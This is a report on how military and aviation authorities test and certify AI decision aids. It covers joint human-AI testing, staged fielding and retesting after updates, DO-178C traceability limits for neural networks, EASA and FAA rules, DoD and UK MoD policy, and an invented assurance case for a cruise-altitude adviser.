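The Ohio State researchers call their method joint activity testing. Testers choose cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the aid performs badly, and score people and the aid together at each level. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method is meant to help testers anticipate performance in situations they did not test. An invented comparison of two displays shows why it matters to score each level separately.

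| Cases | No aid | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 80% | 96% | 91% |
| Aid is slightly wrong | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Aid is badly wrong | 80% | 35% | 68% |
| Overall, if the shares are 90%, 7% and 3% | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| Overall, if the shares are 70%, 10% and 20% | 80% | 82% | 85% |

The separate scores show that display B is safer when the aid is badly wrong and would be the better choice if the aid became much less accurate. Testers who looked only at the average in good conditions would miss this and choose display A. With these scores, testers can also recalculate the average for new conditions without repeating the experiment, provided people respond to each kind of advice as before.

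Predictions about untested cases are riskier in combat than in a hospital because enemies deliberately look for the aid's weaknesses. Testers can rank pictures by haze or distance and see where performance starts to fall, but a truck painted with stripes to confuse the software has no obvious place on such a scale.

The participants in the hospital study judged past cases on a screen, whereas a squad decides together, by radio and shouting, and possibly under fire. Exercises in which two units fight with blanks and laser equipment could add noise, fatigue, confusion and an opponent who adapts, but not real fear. Researchers would have to repeat the study with soldiers before using the nurses' percentages to predict how they would perform.

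Testers may also learn too little if they record only whether people accept the advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that doctors often follow part of a recommendation, and that even a wrong diagnosis may prompt a useful test. Similarly, a false marker might make a soldier look again at a treeline and find a real enemy there. Testers should also record whom the soldiers fired at, how long they took and which threats they missed. But a full mission contains few decisions, so testers still need simpler trials to measure how people respond to particular errors.

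The method's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone and requires expertise. Most of their projects had only 20 to 30 participants. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method for licensing, lists defence and aviation among its applications, but this is not evidence that the method's predictions hold in those fields. Independent tests of the predictions would be more convincing, especially on military tasks.

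### Fielding in stages and retesting updates

Field testing can start with a silent trial, in which the aid runs on real missions but its users don't see the output. Testers compare the recorded advice with what they later learn about each case. This exposes the aid to real weather and worn sensors without the risk of anyone acting on bad advice, but it can't show how people would respond to the aid.

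Next, a few supervised crews could use the aid where an error would do little harm, such as planning a routine route. The size of each stage limits what testers can learn from it. If 20 crews fly 15 missions each without a harmful error, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harmful errors per mission. That bound is less certain if missions by the same crew are correlated. A harmful error that occurs once in 10,000 missions would probably not appear in these 300.

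An update can invalidate much of this evidence. The manual requires a plan for what will trigger new tests after fielding and directs testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear. The automated tests are easy to rerun, so developers can run them after every change. Comparing the old and new versions case by case is more informative than comparing their averages, because if an update corrects 30 errors and introduces 20, the average shows only a small improvement and hides the new errors.

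Trials with people are too expensive to repeat after every change. They are most needed when an update alters the display, the stated confidence or the kinds of error the aid makes. Suppose soldiers have learnt that the old version mistakes tractors for tanks at night. A new version makes fewer errors overall but sometimes mistakes ambulances for tanks by day. The soldiers would keep checking the aid's tank markers at night but trust them by day, so they could make more serious mistakes than they did with the old version.

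### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force tested AI mostly with improvised methods and had no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together. The Pentagon's operational testing office had published no formal department-wide guidance on AI. The committee also found no clear line between developmental testing, which engineers use to improve a system, and operational testing, which checks whether typical users can do their jobs with it. It recommended testing systems throughout their lives, giving a senior official authority over AI testing, and using teams that attack the software to find its weaknesses.

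The 2024 manual now requires testers to check whether users can predict what a system will do and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. These requirements address much of what the committee found missing, but the manual sets no pass mark. In 2025, the department also published a *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and a *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The two kinds of testing still have separate documents, although the manual calls for combining them where possible.

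Methods for testing language-model assistants are still far from complete. The 2023 committee found no measures of how hallucinations in large models affect the tasks people use them for. The manual's instructions to testers include planning for hallucinations, but its scope excludes generative AI, such as models that write text, until test procedures mature. It therefore doesn't cover some of the cockpit assistants and planning tools under development.

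Written guidance also doesn't show how well programmes test. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the think tank Center for a New American Security still warned that technical measures may not match how a system performs in operations.

### Fielding early and learning from use

In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, ordered each of its branches to choose at least three AI projects to accelerate, and said it would rank them by speed and impact. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

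Officials want to speed up testing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth named it among the barriers to remove. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a new board can waive requirements not set by law. These could include some of the manual's requirements.

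There are good arguments for fielding an aid early. Soldiers without one also make fatal mistakes, so delaying a useful aid leads to avoidable deaths. No test range reproduces a war, and soldiers in the field will find problems that testers didn't imagine. The results of long tests can also become outdated, since an enemy can repaint its trucks in a day.

But an army that fields an untested aid does not know whether it will prevent more deaths than it causes. Suppose an aid would prevent ten deaths in six months and cause four. Delaying it for a six-month test would result in six more deaths. If the aid would instead prevent four deaths and cause ten, the delay would save six lives. The case for testing is therefore strongest when the aid's effect is uncertain, the test is short and many units would receive the aid at once.

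Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon's new AI policy measures success by how quickly the military adopts AI, not by how reliable the AI is. This is somewhat overstated, because the policy memo also ranks projects by impact. But a military can measure impact and learn from early use only if it monitors the aid after fielding and finds out which advice was right.

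Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, makes a related objection in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He warns that rushing systems into the field means discovering in battle, against an enemy trying to counter them, that they don't work as intended.

The argument for learning from use is much stronger for rare failures than for common ones. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each use an aid ten times a day. If it fails dangerously in 1% of uses, there will be about 100 dangerous failures on the first day, although 300 trials would very probably have revealed the problem. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, there will be about one failure every ten days, and testers would need about 300,000 trials to rule out a higher rate. For failures that rare, use in the field may be the only practical test.

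When the enemy changes its camouflage, developers can retrain the aid's model and run automated tests overnight. Soldiers' responses to a false or missing marker probably change more slowly, so an army can study them before the war or during a quiet period. The army could then send the retrained model to the front the next morning, provided the overnight tests reveal only kinds of error that soldiers had already faced in those trials.

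## What aviation and defence authorities require

An aviation authority must accept the evidence for a decision aid before the aid can enter service. For most equipment, good test results are not enough, and the authority also wants to know how engineers specified, built and checked the product, an approach known as development assurance. Civil regulators do not certify purely military aircraft, but military authorities borrow many civil methods, so civil decisions about AI also affect what military pilots may use.

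### Why engineers cannot trace a network to its requirements

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, if a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an engineer can point to the lines that compare the altitude with 500 and check the gear. Testers then measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that no test reaches may do something that no requirement calls for.

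A neural network can't be traced to requirements line by line, because it multiplies its inputs by thousands or millions of numbers adjusted in training, and no single number carries out a requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. The network also runs the same code whether it identifies a runway correctly or mistakes a taxiway for one.

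Nobody can write down every feature that identifies a tank in a thermal image, so the training images serve as part of the requirement. If none of them include snow, the developers have not specified what the aid should do in snow.

Testing alone would take far too long for dangerous functions. The table shows the assurance levels for airliners and the usual limit on how often a failure may occur at each level. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure.

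| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people aboard | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major, such as a large rise in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor, such as a slight rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

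The fault behind the Qantas accident caused only one known pitch-down in 28 million flight hours. Level A would need about 100 times as many hours. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator, EASA, will therefore initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B. At lower levels, it will accept only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed.

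### Evidence about data, training and use

Developers start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the aid is meant to work. For a runway detector, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a normal approach angle. Developers use the definition to decide which data to collect, and testers use it to decide which conditions to cover. A runtime monitor can also check whether current conditions fall within it.

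In its guidance, EASA asks developers to show that their data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and to document every step from the raw data to the installed model. The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual divides data into four sets. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to tune it. They share the third with testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth to themselves and add to it over time.

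Learning assurance is the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on new data. One of EASA's objectives calls for a numerical bound on how much worse it might do on new data. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the model's error rate on new examples exceeds its measured error rate by no more than

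√{[ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)] / (2*n*)},

where *n* is the number of independent examples and *M* is the number of different models that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 8 bits each could be any of 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ models. To limit the gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence, developers would need about 28 billion training examples. If they instead measure the finished model on examples that played no part in its development, *M* is 1 and about 15,000 examples are enough. Mathematicians have tighter bounds for some networks, but the difference shows why withheld data is so valuable. Neither bound holds if conditions change.

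EASA wants decision aids to explain to pilots how they reached their results, clearly and early enough for the pilots to use the explanation. This could help a pilot spot an error, but explanations can also make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A display that meets the requirement therefore still needs to be tested with pilots who are given some wrong advice.

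Evidence must still be collected after a system is approved. EASA's guidance includes recording data for safety monitoring and accident investigations, and the American manual instructs testers to support timely detection of changes in the incoming data. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA/RN/2025/04* (2025), a notice from the regulator of British military flying, calls on developers to keep looking for evidence that the system is unsafe. It also suggests using conventionally programmed safety monitors to limit what the AI can do.

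### An assurance case for a cruise-level adviser

An assurance case ties such evidence together in an argument that others can challenge. A good example for sketching one is a pilot aid from Collins Aerospace that recommends the best cruising altitude. It replaces a conventional calculation with a compact neural network that needs much less computing power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, agreed with Collins on how to show that the network meets the rules, and recorded the agreement in a document called an issue paper. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins.

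The case below is invented and is not Collins's own argument. Its main claim is that, within the stated conditions, the aid will not lead a crew to fly at an unsafe altitude.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network matches the conventional calculation | Both agree closely on 5 million combinations of weight, temperature and wind | The conventional calculation is correct | For one combination, the network recommends an altitude the aircraft is too heavy to hold |
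| The installed version matches the tested one | The cockpit computer reproduces all 5 million answers | The processor stays the same | Some answers change when the airline fits a new processor |
| The aid works from correct data | A check rejects impossible weights | Crews enter the right weight | A crew types 62 tonnes instead of 72, and the check accepts it |
| Pilots reject unsafe advice | Pilots in a simulator reject altitudes that are too high | Pilots are as alert on long night flights | After months of correct advice, pilots stop checking |
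| The airline would notice a decline | Software on the ground recalculates each recommendation after the flight | The aircraft records every input | Records are missing for the flights with complaints |

The typing error shows why the last column matters. If the weight entered is ten tonnes too low, the network may recommend an altitude that leaves too little margin above a stall. The conventional calculation would give the same wrong altitude from the same weight, so more tests of the network could never reveal the problem.

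This aid is unusually easy to justify because it has few inputs and developers can calculate the right answer for as many cases as they like. They can't calculate whether a smudge in a thermal image is a tank, or whether a paragraph of emergency advice suits the aircraft. The agreement with the FAA is good evidence that existing procedures can handle a small network, but weak evidence that they can handle image recognition or language models.

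Collins's aid is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot always stays involved. That level is reasonable for cruise altitudes because the crew usually has minutes to think and can look up the maximum altitude for the aircraft's weight elsewhere.

The same reasoning is dangerous for an aid that recommends which engine to shut down. If a safety analyst assumes that pilots will follow one in 100 wrong recommendations, but they follow 75 in 100, as they did with the automated checklist in NASA's simulator, wrong shutdowns will be 75 times as common as the analyst expects. Neighbouring assurance levels in the earlier table differ by a factor of 100, so this assumption can matter almost as much as a whole level.

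### Civil aviation's unfinished rules

EASA sorts AI into three levels by how the person and the system divide the work. Level 1 systems, which include most decision aids, assist a person, for example by highlighting a runway or recommending an airport. Level 2, "human-AI teaming", covers systems that also carry out tasks under a person's direction or supervision. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent.

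In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for three months of public comment. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, covering AI assistance and human-AI teaming. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. EASA does not appear to have issued a final version by October 2026, so the proposal is not yet binding. EASA can still set conditions for individual products, which the company applying for approval must meet.

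EASA is also still revising its technical guidance. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its main concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits and objects to "black box" systems, whose workings users cannot see.

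The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. The FAA plans to use existing procedures wherever they work, start with low-risk uses and learn from real projects. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the roadmap gives no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA expects pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design it. EASA's use of the word "teaming" could make that less clear, although its guidance also keeps people in charge at Levels 1 and 2.

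SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing a joint standard that could bring the two regulators' requirements closer together. It has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September that year, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the committee met that target. The first edition is due to cover only levels C and D. Once published, the standard becomes an accepted route to approval only if regulators adopt it.

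The FAA's main objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, when the agency wants evidence about the model they install. It has listed properties that applicants should measure, such as the expected error and how much a small change in the input alters the output. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments support the FAA's position, because networks from the same training process behaved differently on altered pictures. Evidence of a careful process is therefore not enough to show that a particular model is reliable. But tests of the finished model cannot cover everything, so regulators still ask about the process.

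Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that without a common standard, companies would have to prove the same product safe twice, and many would give up. All three work for manufacturers that would benefit from easier approval. Still, useful products could be lost, including aids that find casualties in bad weather or warn helicopter crews of obstacles. Research is also slow to reach regulators. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) appeared in June, almost two years after the work it describes ended.

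### Binding rules at the Pentagon

The Department of Defense's test manual requires the programmes it covers to evaluate the AI together with its users, and to explain in their test strategy how they will do so. The manual defines AI-enabled systems broadly enough to include advisory aids. The department's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives non-binding advice on earlier, developmental tests.

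The manual also refers to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover an emergency checklist or route planner. Aids that mark targets are harder to classify, because the directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator. Target recognition software could therefore be covered when it is built into a weapon's sight but might not be when it runs on a soldier's map, even if the soldier fires at the same target in both cases.

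Enforcing the rules also requires staff. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He cited redundant work as the reason and estimated that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly.

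Operational testing continues despite the cuts, because the armed services have their own test agencies. But the central office wrote the AI manual and decides on exceptions for the programmes it oversees. With fewer staff, it has less time to question a service's plan or notice that a test set leaves out conditions such as snow.

The AI strategy of January 2026 increases the pressure on these testers by ranking projects partly on speed and allowing officials to waive requirements not set by law. Federal law still requires operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, but many decision aids are small software purchases that this requirement may not cover. The officials' case for speed is strongest for such software, because updates cost little and a unit can often go back to the old version. The case is weaker if nobody has measured what users do when the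 aid is wrong, because a unit cannot reverse a strike by going back to the old version.

### Britain's directive

Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, explicitly covers decision aids, including software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery and software that develops courses of action. Unlike the American manual, it covers some uses of language models, and warns that their believable errors can lead people to make poor decisions.

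JSP 936 requires ("must") staff to build enough confidence in a system to match how much users rely on it. For aids that give advice, it only recommends ("should") that staff identify other sources of the same information and consider how strongly the advice influences the user. These two steps would help expose automation bias.

When the military buys a civilian robot or autonomous system, staff must also identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for, and test how far its performance drops. A similar check would suit decision aids, since the developers of an aid for airliners may never have tested it against an enemy trying to deceive it.

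The Ministry of Defence wants to move quickly to gain productivity and keep a military advantage. It wants staff to learn by doing, without the policy holding back essential research. In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply must assess and manage the extra risk, and should plan how to comply later. This is more honest than claiming a standard that nobody can meet, but it allows an aid to enter service with important evidence missing, provided someone accepts the risk.

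### Who has to test the person and the aid together

The table shows how the main documents treat evidence about users.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Evidence about users |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Proposes requirements for human oversight |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | No detailed requirements |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Publication unconfirmed | Mainly about the model; EUROCAE plans a separate report on human factors for December 2026 |
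| Department of Defense test manual | Binding on covered programmes | Requires evaluation of users and AI together |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on covered weapons | Requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand, and realistic tests |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Binding, with exceptions based on risk | Requires assessment of effects on people, and has a chapter on human/AI teams |
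| Military Aviation Authority notice | Guidance | Asks developers to consider existing performance targets, including those for human decisions |

The American manual has the clearest requirement, but it excludes the language models behind some of the newest cockpit assistants. Those assistants may also avoid the strictest aviation checks because they run on pilots' tablets. In American civil aviation, tablet software generally needs approval for use in flight rather than certification as part of the aircraft, as long as its failure would have no more than a minor effect. A tablet going blank in an emergency may have only a minor effect, because the crew can open the paper handbook. The effect may be more serious if the software confidently names the wrong engine, and only a test with pilots can show how often they would believe it.
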